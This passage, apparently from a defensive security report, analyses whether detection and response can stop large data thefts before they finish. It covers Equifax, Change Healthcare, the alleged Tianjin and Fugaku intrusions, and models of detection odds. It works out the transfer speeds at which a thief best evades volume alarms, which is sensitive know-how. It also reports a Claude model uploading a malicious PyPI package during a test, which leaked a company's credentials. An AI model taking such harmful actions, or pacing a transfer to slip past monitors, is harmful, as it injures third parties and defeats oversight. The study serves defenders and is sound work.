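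It is much less clear whether thieves had taken everything they wanted when they were detected. Palo Alto Networks records only the first confirmed theft. Sophos records a time of exfiltration, but the copying had finished by then only if that time marks the end of the copying.

If it marks the start of the theft, whether the theft finishes before detection depends on the size of the data and the speed of the line. At 1 gigabit per second, about 840 gigabytes can leave in 1.87 hours. A thief who wanted 200 gigabytes of documents would have finished long before detection, while one who wanted 5 terabytes would have had about a sixth of them. At a tenth of that speed, only 84 gigabytes would have left, so even the thief who wanted the documents would not have finished.

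A single time also cannot describe a theft that happens in batches. If an intruder copies one department's files on Monday and another's on Thursday, a defender who detects the attack on Wednesday could still protect the second set.

Leaks are better evidence that thieves obtained something they could use. In 49% of the ransomware cases in which Sophos confirmed a theft in 2025, the stolen data appeared in public within 19.5 days. For business documents, this usually means the theft was complete in the sense used here, since a criminal can extort a company with part of its files. But a leak doesn't show how much more the attacker would have taken with a few more hours. Cases without a leak are also ambiguous, because the victim may have paid to keep the data private.

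Investigators often cannot establish how much data attackers took. Sophos blames missing firewall logs for most of its uncertainty about whether ransomware attackers had stolen anything. Mandiant warns that organisations without definitive evidence may have to assume and disclose the worst case. Some thefts that appear complete in public accounts may therefore have been partial. None of the three companies, Sophos, Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks, reports how many thefts defenders interrupted midway.

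## Large thefts with known dates

Individual incidents can show how far a theft had got when the victim noticed it, which the yearly figures mostly cannot. The dates are known well enough to do this for two large thefts, one from the American credit bureau Equifax in 2017 and one from Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments, in 2024. Much less is certain about two intrusions at supercomputing centres that became public in 2026, one in Tianjin, China, and one at the Japanese research institute RIKEN.

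Dividing the volume stolen by the time between the first and last known theft gives an average transfer rate. The data usually moved faster than this average, because thieves spend part of the time searching or waiting. A thief who copies 10 gigabytes in two minutes every night for a month averages 0.9 megabits per second, although the data moves at 667 megabits per second during each copy.

### Equifax

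On 10 March 2017, unidentified attackers broke into Equifax's website for disputing errors in credit reports, according to *Data Protection*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office. They used a flaw in Apache Struts, software for building web applications, that the US government had warned about two days earlier. They confirmed that they could run commands on the server but did not take any data.

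Equifax says the intrusion that led to the theft was a separate incident that began on 13 May. Its staff detected the intrusion on 29 July, 77 days later (GAO says "about 76 days"). If the same people carried out both break-ins, the dwell time was 141 days.

It is less clear when most of the data left. GAO dates the start of the extraction to 13 May. In the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Indictment* (2020), a grand jury accused four members of the Chinese military of the theft. Prosecutors allege that an intruder looked up table names in a database and sampled some records on 13 May, and that the group then spent several weeks working out how the databases were organised and how many records they held.

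The first download with a specific date in the indictment was on about 6 July. An intruder searched a database for names, addresses and social security numbers, compressed the results, downloaded them and deleted the archive. On about 10 July an intruder packed 49 directories into another archive, split it into 600-megabyte pieces and sent them to a server in the Netherlands. The downloads continued until about 30 July.

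If these July downloads were the bulk of the theft, Equifax had 54 days to find the intruders before they took most of the data. But prosecutors give these downloads as examples and do not rule out earlier ones.

Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for malicious activity, but the device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic token that authenticates a server, to inspect encrypted traffic. The certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach, and encrypted traffic had passed through uninspected since then. The intruders sent commands and removed data over encrypted connections.

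On 29 July, a network administrator replaced the certificate during routine checks. Inspection resumed, and the administrator noticed system commands that were not part of normal operations. Replacing the certificate was enough for Equifax to see the intruders, so a valid certificate would probably have exposed them weeks earlier.

According to the indictment, the attackers took the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 145 million Americans. At an estimated 200 bytes a person, roughly enough for those details and an address, the data would come to 29 gigabytes before compression. Spread over the 78 days from 13 May to 30 July, that is an average of 34 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. Even if all of it left between 6 and 30 July, the average would have been only 112 kilobits per second.

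Connection speed almost certainly didn't limit the intruders, since a line of 1 gigabit per second can carry 29 gigabytes in just under four minutes. Finding the data took time, as they ran about 9,000 queries, or some 115 a day. To stay hidden, they also routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries, and according to the indictment they split up the files partly to lower the risk of detection.

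At the average rate, cutting the attackers off one day earlier would have prevented the theft of about 0.4 gigabytes, or the records of 1.9 million people, a little over 1% of the total. The true figure could be much higher or lower because the downloads came in bursts.

### Change Healthcare

The thieves who attacked Change Healthcare were much quicker. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told the US Senate that criminals got in on 12 February 2024. They used stolen login details on a Citrix portal, which gives staff remote access to their desktops. The portal did not require multi-factor authentication, which asks for proof of identity in addition to a password.

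Witty testified that the attackers broke into Change Healthcare's systems on 12 February. The company dates the theft to between 17 and 20 February, and it learned of the intrusion on 21 February, when the attackers deployed ransomware. The time to exfiltration was therefore five days and the dwell time nine. The HIPAA Journal, which covers medical privacy, gives 17 to 20 February as the dates when the intruder had access to the systems, but those are the company's dates for the copying.

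Change Healthcare confirmed on 7 March that a substantial quantity of data had been taken from its systems, so detection latency was, strictly speaking, 19 days. The more relevant date for stopping the copying is 21 February, when the company disconnected its systems. The copying had ended between a few hours and about a day and a half before that.

The company has been more exact about the number of people affected than about the volume of data. By October 2024 it had notified about 100 million people, according to Krebs on Security (2024), and its final estimate was 192.7 million. The figures in terabytes come from criminals. SecurityWeek's *Change Healthcare Confirms BlackCat Ransomware Attack* reports that the ransomware group, BlackCat, claimed 6 TB. SC Media's *Change Healthcare breach data may be in hands of new ransomware group* reports that a different group, RansomHub, later claimed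 to have 4 TB.

RansomHub's claim does not independently support BlackCat's, because both groups' data came from the same theft. UnitedHealth paid BlackCat a $22 million ransom to have the data deleted. BlackCat then shut down without paying its affiliate, the partner who had carried out the attack. The affiliate still had a copy of the data and took it to RansomHub, which asked for another payment.

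Some evidence suggests the claims are in the right range. The Nebraska Attorney General, who is suing the company, also alleges that the hacker took terabytes of data. And 4 to 6 TB is 21 to 31 kilobytes for each of the 192.7 million people, or about a few pages of plain text. That seems reasonable for medical and billing records, though it doesn't prove the figure.

The exact hours are unavailable, so the copying could have lasted from just over two days to four. If it took three days, the average rate was 123 megabits per second for 4 TB or 185 for 6 TB. Across the full range of durations, the average was between 93 and 278 megabits per second. An ordinary business connection could sustain any of these rates without special equipment.

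Change Healthcare may also have been able to notice sooner, but this is less certain than in Equifax's case. The District Court of Lancaster County, Nebraska's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2025) has the best list of possible warning signs. The state alleges that someone posted a low-level employee's username and password in a Telegram chat on 11 February, and that a hacker who used them then created accounts with administrator powers and installed malware and several backdoors. It also alleges that the company's monitoring was inadequate in general, and that it lacked adequate means of detecting an intruder who was mapping the network.

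The judge had to treat these allegations as true to decide whether the case could go ahead, so they are not findings. If they are right, the intruder did several conspicuous things in the five days before the copying began. Creating a new administrator account leaves a record on most systems, and someone who checked that record could have prevented the whole theft. The allegations do not establish whether any of this set off an alert that staff missed.

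The outgoing traffic might also have revealed the theft. Two or three days at more than 100 megabits per second would stand out at a small firm, but Change Healthcare handles about half of all American medical claims and presumably sends out a great deal of data on a normal day. To notice the theft, its staff might have had to check where the data was going as well as how much there was.

Cutting the attackers off one day earlier, on 20 February, would have saved at most about 2 TB, and nothing if the last files had already left that morning. The 2 TB figure assumes that the 6 TB left at a steady rate from late on 17 February until late on 20 February, and that the cutoff came as the last day began. To save most of the data, the company would have needed to act by 18 February, three days before it knew anything was wrong.

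### The alleged theft from Tianjin

On 6 February 2026, a group or person calling itself FlamingChina posted data samples on Telegram that supposedly came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. The full set was said to be more than 10 petabytes (10,000 TB), well over a thousand times the amount claimed in the Change Healthcare case.

Almost everything known about how it happened comes from the alleged hacker. NetAskari's *NSCC hack update* describes a Telegram conversation with a contact who claimed to be mainly responsible. The contact said he got in through a compromised part of the centre's VPN, the encrypted connection people use to log in from outside. He said he then used a botnet, a network of machines under his control, to copy the data piece by piece over about six months. CNN reported the same account but could not verify it.

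The samples are better evidence. According to BGR's *China Just Allegedly Suffered The Biggest Hack In The Country's History*, experts who have seen them think they look genuine, and the samples include missile schematics and documents marked secret. The Chinese government has not acknowledged a breach. Genuine samples suggest that someone took documents from somewhere sensitive, but a person with only a few gigabytes of real documents could post the same samples and claim any total. The sellers wanted a large sum in cryptocurrency, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

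Moving ten petabytes in six months requires an average of 5.1 gigabits per second, or about 55 TB a day. That rate is about 27 times the faster of the three-day estimates for Change Healthcare. It is possible at a supercomputing centre, which needs fast connections so that its users can move their results, some of which are very large files.

A botnet would make each connection less conspicuous. With 1,000 machines, each would receive about 5 megabits per second, no more than a video stream. But the total leaving the centre would be the same, and anyone who looked at a graph of outgoing traffic could have seen it unless normal use was much heavier. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* cites NetAskari's own doubts, saying it would be quite a feat to get so much data out of a high-security facility for months without anyone noticing.

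Storage may be a bigger problem than bandwidth. The contact told NetAskari that the botnet also holds the stolen data. A thousand machines would each need 10 TB of free space, more than most computers have. Ten thousand machines would each need 1 TB, and their owners would have to overlook the missing space as well as the traffic.

The claim therefore doesn't qualify as a theft with known dates, because nobody has established when the intruder got in, when the copying started or stopped, or whether the centre noticed before the samples appeared. If the contact's story is true and the copying was over by 6 February, it must have begun by early August 2025, and stopping it one day earlier would have kept 55 TB, or about 0.5% of the total, from being taken. The Change Healthcare theft was much smaller but is far better evidence of how quickly terabytes can leave a real victim's network.

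### Interruptions

RIKEN may have interrupted a theft in November 2026, when it took its supercomputer Fugaku offline after an intrusion. Udinmwen (2026), in *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer*, reports that the hackers had planted malware and stolen the credentials of more than 4,500 users. RIKEN did not know what had left its network. The shutdown could have interrupted a large transfer, come after the hackers had finished, or prevented a theft that had not started.

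The shutdown probably came too late to protect the credentials. At 200 bytes each, 4,500 usernames and passwords take up less than a megabyte, which a 1-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under a hundredth of a second. Research data on a supercomputer can run to many terabytes, so the shutdown may have come in time to protect most of it. Nobody can tell without a record of the outgoing traffic, so the Fugaku shutdown doesn't count as a confirmed success.

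Confirmed cases of companies stopping a data theft may be hard to find partly because companies have little reason to disclose them. Nebraska's notification law, which the court quotes in the Change Healthcare case, requires a company to tell residents about a breach only if its investigation finds that someone has misused their information or is reasonably likely to do so. A company that expels an intruder before any personal data leaves may never have to tell the public.

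Equifax's interruption of the theft is the best documented of these four cases, but it came far too late. On 29 July, after recognising the intrusion, Equifax blocked several of the internet addresses the commands came from. Its security staff saw more suspicious activity the next day and took the whole dispute website offline. Prosecutors allege that on about the same day one of the accused reached an Equifax server through a machine in Singapore.

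The Equifax thieves had about 34 servers to choose from, so blocking a few addresses was a weak defence. Taking the website offline cut off the route they had been using from any server, but it also stopped consumers from disputing errors online. The response took about a day. At their average rate, the thieves would have copied very little data in that time. A day's delay would have let the Change Healthcare thieves copy between 1 and 3 TB, depending on how much they took in total and how long it took them.

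By the definition used here, the Equifax theft was complete before the shutdown, because the intruders already had usable records on 145 million Americans. The shutdown may still have protected other data they wanted, since Equifax keeps records on hundreds of millions of people.

### Detection compared with the length of the theft

The time from the first theft to detection, divided by the time from the first theft to the last, is below 1 if detection came before the copying ended. For both Equifax and Change Healthcare, the table dates detection to when the defenders noticed the intruder, because they began cutting off access then, before they had worked out what had been stolen.

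Equifax's ratio is slightly below 1 only because the thieves were still stealing data when the administrator replaced the certificate. If they had not been caught, the theft would have lasted longer and the ratio would have been even lower for the same 77 days of inattention. The ratio also depends on how slowly the thieves copied the data. At a continuous 1 gigabit per second, copying the Equifax data would have taken four minutes, and copying 6 TB from Change Healthcare would have taken a little over 13 hours. Change Healthcare's defenders would then have had much longer to react than Equifax's, although Change Healthcare comes second in the table.

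| Incident | First theft to detection | First to last theft | Ratio | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 77 days | 78 days | 0.99 | 34 kilobits per second (estimated volume) |
| Change Healthcare | 4 days | About 3 days | About 1.3 | 123 to 185 megabits per second (thieves' volumes) |
| Tianjin, alleged | Unknown | 6 months, by the hacker's account | At least 1, if nobody noticed before the samples appeared | 5.1 gigabits per second (hacker's volume) |
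| Fugaku | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

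## When detection and response can beat a transfer

A defender can stop a theft partway only if detecting it and cutting it off together take less time than copying the data. Similar rules already existed for computer networks in general and for guarded buildings.

### Measuring protection in time

The security writer Winn Schwartau proposed that organisations measure their security in time, first in an article, *Time-based security explained* (1998), and then in a book, *Time Based Security* (1999). By his rule, a network is secure if

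protection time > detection time + reaction time.

Protection time is how long the defences delay an attacker. Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop whose window breaks at the first blow, so its protection time is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the robbers count on two minutes before the police arrive, which gives them 121 seconds to take what they can. He calls this the exposure time.

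Schwartau also sets protection time to zero for networks, because nobody can measure how long a firewall will resist an attacker. His sample network detects an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying someone takes two minutes, that person needs five more to get into position to act, and the fix takes another two. During the total exposure time of 9 minutes 10 seconds, a thief could copy 69 gigabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second line. That is more than twice the estimated size of the stolen Equifax records, but only about 3% of the 2 TB file in the worked timeline.

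So a large file has some protection time even after every other defence has failed. Unlike the strength of a firewall, this time is easy to calculate from the file's size and the speed of the line.

Physical security has a stricter version of the rule. Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US government, teaches it to people who guard nuclear material. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) calls it the principle of timely detection, which means that the guards' response must take less time than the intruder still needs when the first alarm goes off. Mary Lynn Garcia, who worked at Sandia and wrote a textbook on the subject, said in an interview for *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) that if the police take 20 minutes to arrive, the owner needs more than 20 minutes of delay.

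Delaying an intruder helps defenders only after an alarm has gone off. If a burglar spends an hour cutting through a wall that has no sensors, the guards get no extra time to respond. Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010) therefore recommends putting sensors towards the perimeter and barriers close to the target.

### The condition for copied data

For a data theft, the defender succeeds if

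detection latency + response latency < f × size ÷ rate,

where f is the fraction of the data that the thief needs. The right-hand side is the transfer time.

In the worked timeline, detection and response took three hours together, which saved part of the 2 TB file. But a thief who needed only half the file would have had it by 11:13, 13 minutes after the alert and 47 minutes before someone cut the line at noon. Three hours was fast enough only if f, the fraction the thief needed, was above about 68%.

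Aragon calls the last moment when an alarm is still useful the critical detection point. With a response latency of one hour and f equal to one, this point fell at about 12:27, an hour before the last byte was due to leave. If the team had needed five hours to respond, it would have fallen at 08:27, before the copying started, so no alarm on outgoing data could have protected the file.

For customer records, f is very small because each record is useful without the others. One per cent of the Equifax records would cover 1.45 million people and take up about 0.29 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit line can carry in 2.3 seconds. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) treats a much smaller theft, ten credit card numbers over six hours, as worth detecting. With data like this, a fast response limits the number of victims but can rarely prevent the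 theft altogether.

For a single file of model weights, f is plausibly close to one. A model runs as a series of layers, each using the output of the one before, so a gap in the middle affects everything after it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. A thief with enough computing power might be able to repair a small gap by training the model further, so f could be somewhat below one. It is also lower for a server that holds several models, since each model works without the others.

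### Alerts before the transfer starts

An alert before the copying starts makes detection latency negative. If it comes a time A earlier, the condition becomes

response latency < A + f × size ÷ rate.

With eight hours' warning, the team in the worked timeline could have taken almost 12 and a half hours to respond and still kept part of the 2 TB file from leaving. The warning matters even more when f is small. A thief who needs 1% of the file has it 2 minutes 40 seconds after the transfer starts. Hardly any team can respond that fast, but eight hours' warning would give the team time to prevent the theft.

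Change Healthcare's intruders were inside for five days before they started copying data, so an alert on the first day would have given the company several days to respond. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, looked for similar timings in the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security incidents. Among almost 1,800 cases of hacking or malware, they found only five with an exact time to exfiltration. Four of those also had a discovery time precise enough to compare, and in all four the theft came before the discovery. In one, the data left after seven days and the victim discovered the intrusion after ten. In another, the data left after two months and the victim discovered the intrusion after a year.

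Farhang and Grossklags treat time to exfiltration as the protection time in Schwartau's rule. The database records that time only up to when the first data left. This suits small thefts, but the victim of a larger one can also detect and respond during the transfer. In the researchers' mathematical model, a defender can regain control of a system by resetting it, but a reset doesn't take back data that an attacker has already copied.

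A defender can get some warning of theft by watching how data moves inside the network. *Malicious Overtones* (2019) tested methods of spotting theft in traffic records and found that it was hard to detect at web servers, because they normally send out so much data. It recommended watching internal traffic to these servers from the organisation's main data stores. If a thief has to copy a 2 TB file to a web server before sending it out, and each step runs at 1 gigabit per second, an alert at the start of the first step leaves 8 hours 53 minutes to stop the theft, compared with 4 hours 27 minutes for an alert at the start of the second.

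### Detection as a matter of chance

The analysis so far has treated the defender's detection latency as a known number, but it varies, and some thefts are never noticed. Garcia's textbook accounts for this in buildings with a method called EASI. Its appendix *EASI Model* explains that the method calculates the probability that guards receive an alarm while they still have enough time to respond.

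The simplest equivalent for data theft assumes a constant probability of detection each day, p, so a theft lasting T days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues use this formula with p = 0.1%. The two durations below are roughly their estimates for stealing a large model with and without compressing it first.

| Chance of detection per day | 4-day theft goes unnoticed | 118-day theft goes unnoticed |
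|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 89% |
| 1% | 96% | 31% |
| 5% | 81% | 0.2% |

If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing the theft each day, a 118-day theft almost always fails and a four-day theft usually succeeds. To have an even chance of noticing the theft before it ends, the defender needs a daily chance of about 0.6% over 118 days, but about 16% over four. Shortening a theft from months to days therefore makes the defender's job much harder, even if the thief is just as visible each day.

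These figures are for detecting the theft, and stopping it takes longer. If the response takes a day, an alert on the fourth day of a four-day theft is too late. Only alerts in the first three days are early enough, so with a 5% chance of detection each day, the thief's chance of success rises from 81% to 86%.

### How speed changes the odds

Assuming a constant daily chance of detection makes a fast theft look safer than it is. Under the formula, a thief who copies everything in an hour runs almost no risk of detection, but a sudden surge of outgoing data is one of the easier things to notice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out.

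To include it, the detection rate has to depend on the speed of the theft, r. The mathematician B. O. Koopman worked out the necessary formula for search operations in 1946. As Phalanx (2022) quotes him, a searcher who looks continuously under unchanging conditions has found the target by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the detection rate. A theft of size S lasts S ÷ r days, so it goes unnoticed with probability

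exp(−λ(r) × S ÷ r).

For small daily chances this is almost the same as the previous formula. A chance of 1% a day corresponds to a λ of 0.01005.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that λ(r) = 0.005 + r² per day, with r in terabytes per day. The constant 0.005 represents everything that could expose the thief at any transfer speed, such as a malware scan, an unfamiliar account or a warning from outside. The r² term represents alarms on the volume of traffic. At 1 TB a day, the defender has a 63% chance of noticing the theft each day.

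There is a reason to use the square of the speed. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, start from a classical result about the best possible alarm for a change in a stream of measurements. When false alarms are rare, its average delay is roughly

log(time between false alarms) ÷ D,

where D measures how different the stream looks after the change. If normal traffic follows a bell curve, D is half the square of the extra traffic, counted in standard deviations (a measure of how much the traffic usually varies). Suppose a defender measures traffic every hour and accepts one false alarm per 1,000 hours. A theft that adds one standard deviation takes about 14 hours to detect. One that adds half as much takes about 55 hours, four times as long, although the thief needs only twice as long to copy the file. So halving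 the speed cuts the detection rate to a quarter, as r² does.

For a 2 TB file, the exponent in the formula is

(0.005 + r²) × 2 ÷ r = 0.01 ÷ r + 2r.

As the theft gets faster, the first term shrinks because the thief is exposed for fewer days, and the second grows because the traffic is more conspicuous. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at r = √0.005, or about 0.07 TB per day. The theft then takes 28 days, and the exponent is 0.283. The thief's chance of going unnoticed is e^(−0.283), or 75%, which is the highest at any speed and therefore the defender's worst case.

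The table compares this defence with two others. One has volume alarms and nothing else, and the other has a constant term of 0.02.

| Speed (TB per day) | Days to copy 2 TB | Unnoticed, volume alarms only | Unnoticed, constant term 0.005 | Unnoticed, constant term 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 98% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.07 | 29 | 87% | 75% | 49% |
| 0.14 | 14 | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 37% | 36% | 34% |
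| 2 | 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

All three defences catch 98% of thefts at 2 TB per day, so testing at that speed would not show a difference between them. A thief can usually choose the speed, so a defence should be judged by its result at the speed that suits the thief best. Sandia applies the same reasoning to buildings, where detection has to be timely along every path an intruder could take.

If volume alarms are the only means of detection, the thief's chance of success approaches 100% as the transfer slows. A slower theft takes more days, but the chance of detection each day falls faster than the number of days rises. A more sensitive alarm would not solve this, because the thief could regain the same chance of success by slowing the transfer further.

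Raising the constant term from 0.005 to 0.02 lowers the worst case from 75% to 57% and moves it to a transfer speed of about 0.14 TB per day. Making the volume alarms four times as sensitive, so that the second term is 4r², would also lower the worst case to 57%, because the exponent at the worst speed depends on the product of the two terms' coefficients. A defender can therefore raise whichever coefficient is cheaper to raise, provided neither is zero.

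### What the size of the file changes

In this model, the worst speed for the defender doesn't depend on the file's size. At that speed, doubling the file from 2 TB to 4 TB would lengthen the transfer from 28 days to 57 and lower the thief's chance of success from 75% to 57%. Quadrupling the constant term would protect the file as much as doubling its size.

*A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) reached a similar result about speed. In its model, the thief chooses a route and a duration, and the defender chooses how much extra traffic should set off an alert. As the amount of data grew, the thief's best duration rose from 40–50 rounds to 280–350, which kept the speed roughly constant. However, the thief in this model gains from every piece of data stolen, and the expected amount stolen hardly changed with the size of the file, so a larger file is safer only if the thief needs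 most of it.

The value of f matters just as much in the speed-dependent model. At the worst speed, a thief who needs the whole 2 TB file fails 25% of the time, but a thief who can use any part of it would take an average of 1.74 TB, counting attempts the defender interrupts.

In both models, the thief does best by knowing how the alarms work. The survey *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) describes one response from a 2017 study by Durkota and colleagues. In their model, a defender who varied the alarm threshold at random lost 30% less data than one who kept it fixed.

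### When the response is too slow

The table gives the chance that a theft goes unnoticed, but a fast theft that is noticed can still succeed if the defender responds too slowly. At 1 gigabit per second, or 10.8 TB per day, the example's alarms would detect the theft after about 12 minutes on average, and transferring the 2 TB file would take 4 hours 27 minutes. With a response latency of one hour, the thief would almost never succeed. With four hours, the thief would succeed about 12% of the time, and with five hours, every time.

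If the response is slow, the fastest transfer can therefore be the defender's worst case. On a line of 10 gigabits per second, the file could leave in under 27 minutes, so even a one-hour response would be too slow, however quickly the alarm went off. The defender has to check both slow transfers, where the problem is detection, and fast ones, which may finish before anyone can respond.

The thief may also speed up after the alarm. Sandia advises designers of physical defences to assume that an intruder will act covertly until detected and openly afterwards. In the 28-day theft, a thief who learned of the alarm could use the full 1-gigabit line during a one-hour response and take another 0.45 TB. To save part of the file, the defender would have to notice the theft before the thief had taken 1.55 TB, which would happen on about day 22. Speeding up would raise the thief's chance of success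 from 75% to 80%.

### Whether each day is a fresh chance

The formulas assume that each day gives the defender a new and independent chance of detection. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, stressed that his methods for visual search depended on a similar condition, that separate glimpses are essentially independent trials. The assumption fails when a monitoring system has a blind spot, because the system will miss the same theft every day. Equifax went 76 days without an alert, and the passing days did not make one more likely, because the inspection device could not read the thieves' traffic until an administrator replaced the expired certificate.

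Spey and Rogozinski (2024), in *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, used real intrusions from the VERIS Community Database to test the assumption that the chance of detection is constant. They concluded that the data were consistent with this assumption, but fitted the model separately to intrusions with durations recorded in days, weeks, months and years, because people tend to round durations to whole units.

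| Unit of the record | Number of records | Fitted chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 203 | 25% per day |
| Weeks | 113 | 33% per week |
| Months | 663 | 23% per month |
| Years | 266 | 31% per year |

A single rate cannot produce all four rows. At 25% per day, fewer than one intrusion in 5,000 would last a month, yet three quarters of the intrusions in these records lasted months or years. Farhang and Grossklags's figures from an earlier version of the same database do not fit a single rate either. Victims discovered 23% of the intrusions within 20 days. At a constant rate, the share would have reached 55% within 60 days, but it was 33%.

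The most likely explanation is that some intrusions are much harder to notice than others. If so, using the average chance of detection makes the defence look better than it is. If every theft had a 1% chance of detection per day, 31% would go unnoticed for 118 days. If half had a 0.1% daily chance and the other half 1.9%, the average would still be 1%, but 50% would go unnoticed for that long.

The chance of detection on one day can also depend on earlier days in a way that helps the defender. An increase in traffic that could be chance on a single day is less likely to be chance if it lasts a month. CuSum, the alarm that Ramtin and colleagues analyse, adds up this evidence over time and goes off when the total passes a threshold. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* similarly finds that inspecting longer periods of traffic makes slow thefts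 detectable. With such methods the chance of detection rises as a theft goes on, so a long theft can be riskier for the thief than the constant-rate formula implies.

### One channel and a known normal level

The speed-dependent model also assumes that all the data leaves through one channel and that the defender watches it. If an organisation has four outgoing lines and measures each separately, a theft spread evenly across them adds only a quarter of r to each. The four volume terms then add up to r² ÷ 4, so the worst case rises from 75% to 87%. Measuring the total outgoing traffic restores the original r², if the total is no more variable than a single line. A channel that nobody measures has no volume term, so only the constant term applies to it.

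How well alarms can work on a single channel depends on the channel's normal traffic. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) tested a detector for data hidden in DNS traffic, the requests computers send to look up internet addresses. With a 1% false alarm rate, it could detect thefts as slow as 0.7 bytes per second. At that speed, a 2 TB file would take about 90,000 years to leave, so a thief could not practically send one through DNS slowly enough to avoid detection, but ten 16-digit card numbers would take less than four minutes. Setting the detector to give fewer false alarms raised the minimum speed it could detect.

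Most channels carry far more legitimate data, so the defender has to know how much is normal to notice an excess. In Caulfield's model, an alert goes off when traffic exceeds its average by a chosen number of standard deviations. At 1.5 standard deviations, ordinary traffic sets off a false alarm in about 7% of periods, and at 3 in about 0.1%. The lower threshold prevented almost all theft, but the cost of investigating the false alarms could exceed the savings. When Caulfield made normal traffic more variable, the thief's best strategy was to copy faster, and the thief could expect to steal more.

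Ramtin and colleagues show that if the extra traffic is small enough compared with the normal variation, the average time to detect it grows in proportion to the time between false alarms. Detecting the theft then takes about as long, on average, as waiting for a false alarm, and making false alarms rarer delays detection by a similar factor.

Even their analysis assumes that the defender knows exactly how normal traffic behaves. A real defender has to estimate this from past traffic, and normal traffic changes as the business does. If a theft was already under way when the defender took the measurements, the estimate includes the theft, and an alarm based on it may never go off if the theft continues at the same speed.

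## How long detection and response take in practice

Stopping data theft once it has started takes five steps. A device records an event, software raises an alert, a person or program judges whether the alert is real, someone decides what to do, and someone or something cuts the connection. Detection latency is the time the first three steps take, and response latency is the time the last two take. Published figures usually cover several steps at once, so times for a single step mostly come from individual cases.

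### From the first record to the cut

Computers can record an event almost instantly, but many victims have no record at all. Sophos found unprotected systems in 29% of its 2025 cases, and missing logs were even more common. Without a record, software can't raise an alert, and investigators may never establish when the theft began.

Software can handle all five steps without waiting for a person, though not always quickly enough. During a test in 2026, a Claude AI model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. That is fast for a defender, but 15 computers had already downloaded and run the package. One belonged to a security company that installs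 new packages to check them for malware. The package had already sent out that company's credentials, which can take a fraction of a second.

In 2019 CrowdStrike surveyed 1,900 senior IT professionals, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Incident response times still too long* gives the average time to detect, investigate and contain an incident as 162 hours, or almost seven days. MSSP Alert's *Organizations Need to Address “Breakout Time” CrowdStrike Report Says* puts containment alone at 31 hours. The 2 TB file in the worked timeline takes less than four and a half hours to copy, so a team that needed 31 hours to cut the connection would lose the whole file even if it received an alert as soon as copying began.

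These figures are old and self-reported, and the company that collected them sells faster detection. Containment can also include cleaning up many machines, which takes much longer than cutting one connection.

The decision to act can be the slowest step. At one client that Sophos was monitoring, an intruder tricked employees into entering their passwords on a fake login page, then used one of their accounts to phish colleagues in the same way. The client was slow to reset the stolen passwords, and nearly a week later the intruder sent a third round of emails from another employee's account. The intruder had also stolen a session token, which keeps a user logged in and lasts 90 days by default in Microsoft's login system. To cut off such an intruder, a defender has to cancel the token as well as change the password.

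Judging and deciding also depend on whether anyone is at work. Sophos reports that 78.85% of thefts happened outside office hours, slightly more than chance would produce. MEA Tech Watch's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026) gives 65%, slightly less than chance, but Sophos's own report is the better source. In Sophos's data, 37% of the 321 attacks with a known starting time began between 11pm and 3am, which is only 17% of the day.

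If a company's analysts work from 8am to 6pm on weekdays and nobody covers the other hours, an alert at 11pm on a Monday goes unread for nine hours, and one at 6pm on a Friday goes unread for 62. The average wait for an alert at a random time of the week is 13.8 hours, long enough for an attacker to transfer 6.2 TB over a 1 gigabit-per-second connection.

### What constant monitoring changes

Median dwell time was two days for Sophos's monitored clients and five days for those who called for help later, but this difference doesn't reliably show how much monitoring shortens dwell time. A monitoring service sees many small incidents that end quickly, while companies that call in a response team have usually discovered something serious. The two groups of companies may also differ in other ways.

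The previous year's figures from Sophos separate ransomware from other attacks:

| Median dwell time, 2024 cases | Under monitoring | Called for help later |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 3 days | 4 days |
| Other attacks | 1 day | 11.5 days |

The ransomware medians differ by only a day, probably because these attackers reveal themselves within days regardless of who is monitoring. The medians for other attacks differ by more than ten days, which suggests that monitoring matters most when the intruder has no reason to contact the victim.

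But part of this pattern comes from how Sophos sorts its cases. If a monitoring team removes a ransomware group on the first day, before it encrypts anything, the case usually counts as a network breach and lowers the median for other attacks. Only the intrusions the team failed to stop remain in the ransomware row. Monitoring may therefore shorten ransomware intrusions by more than one day and other intrusions by less than ten days.

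Dwell time also excludes the time taken to respond. Monitored clients probably respond faster as well, because they already have analysts who know their systems, while clients without monitoring may have to hire a firm and give it access before anyone can act.

### The 1-10-60 target

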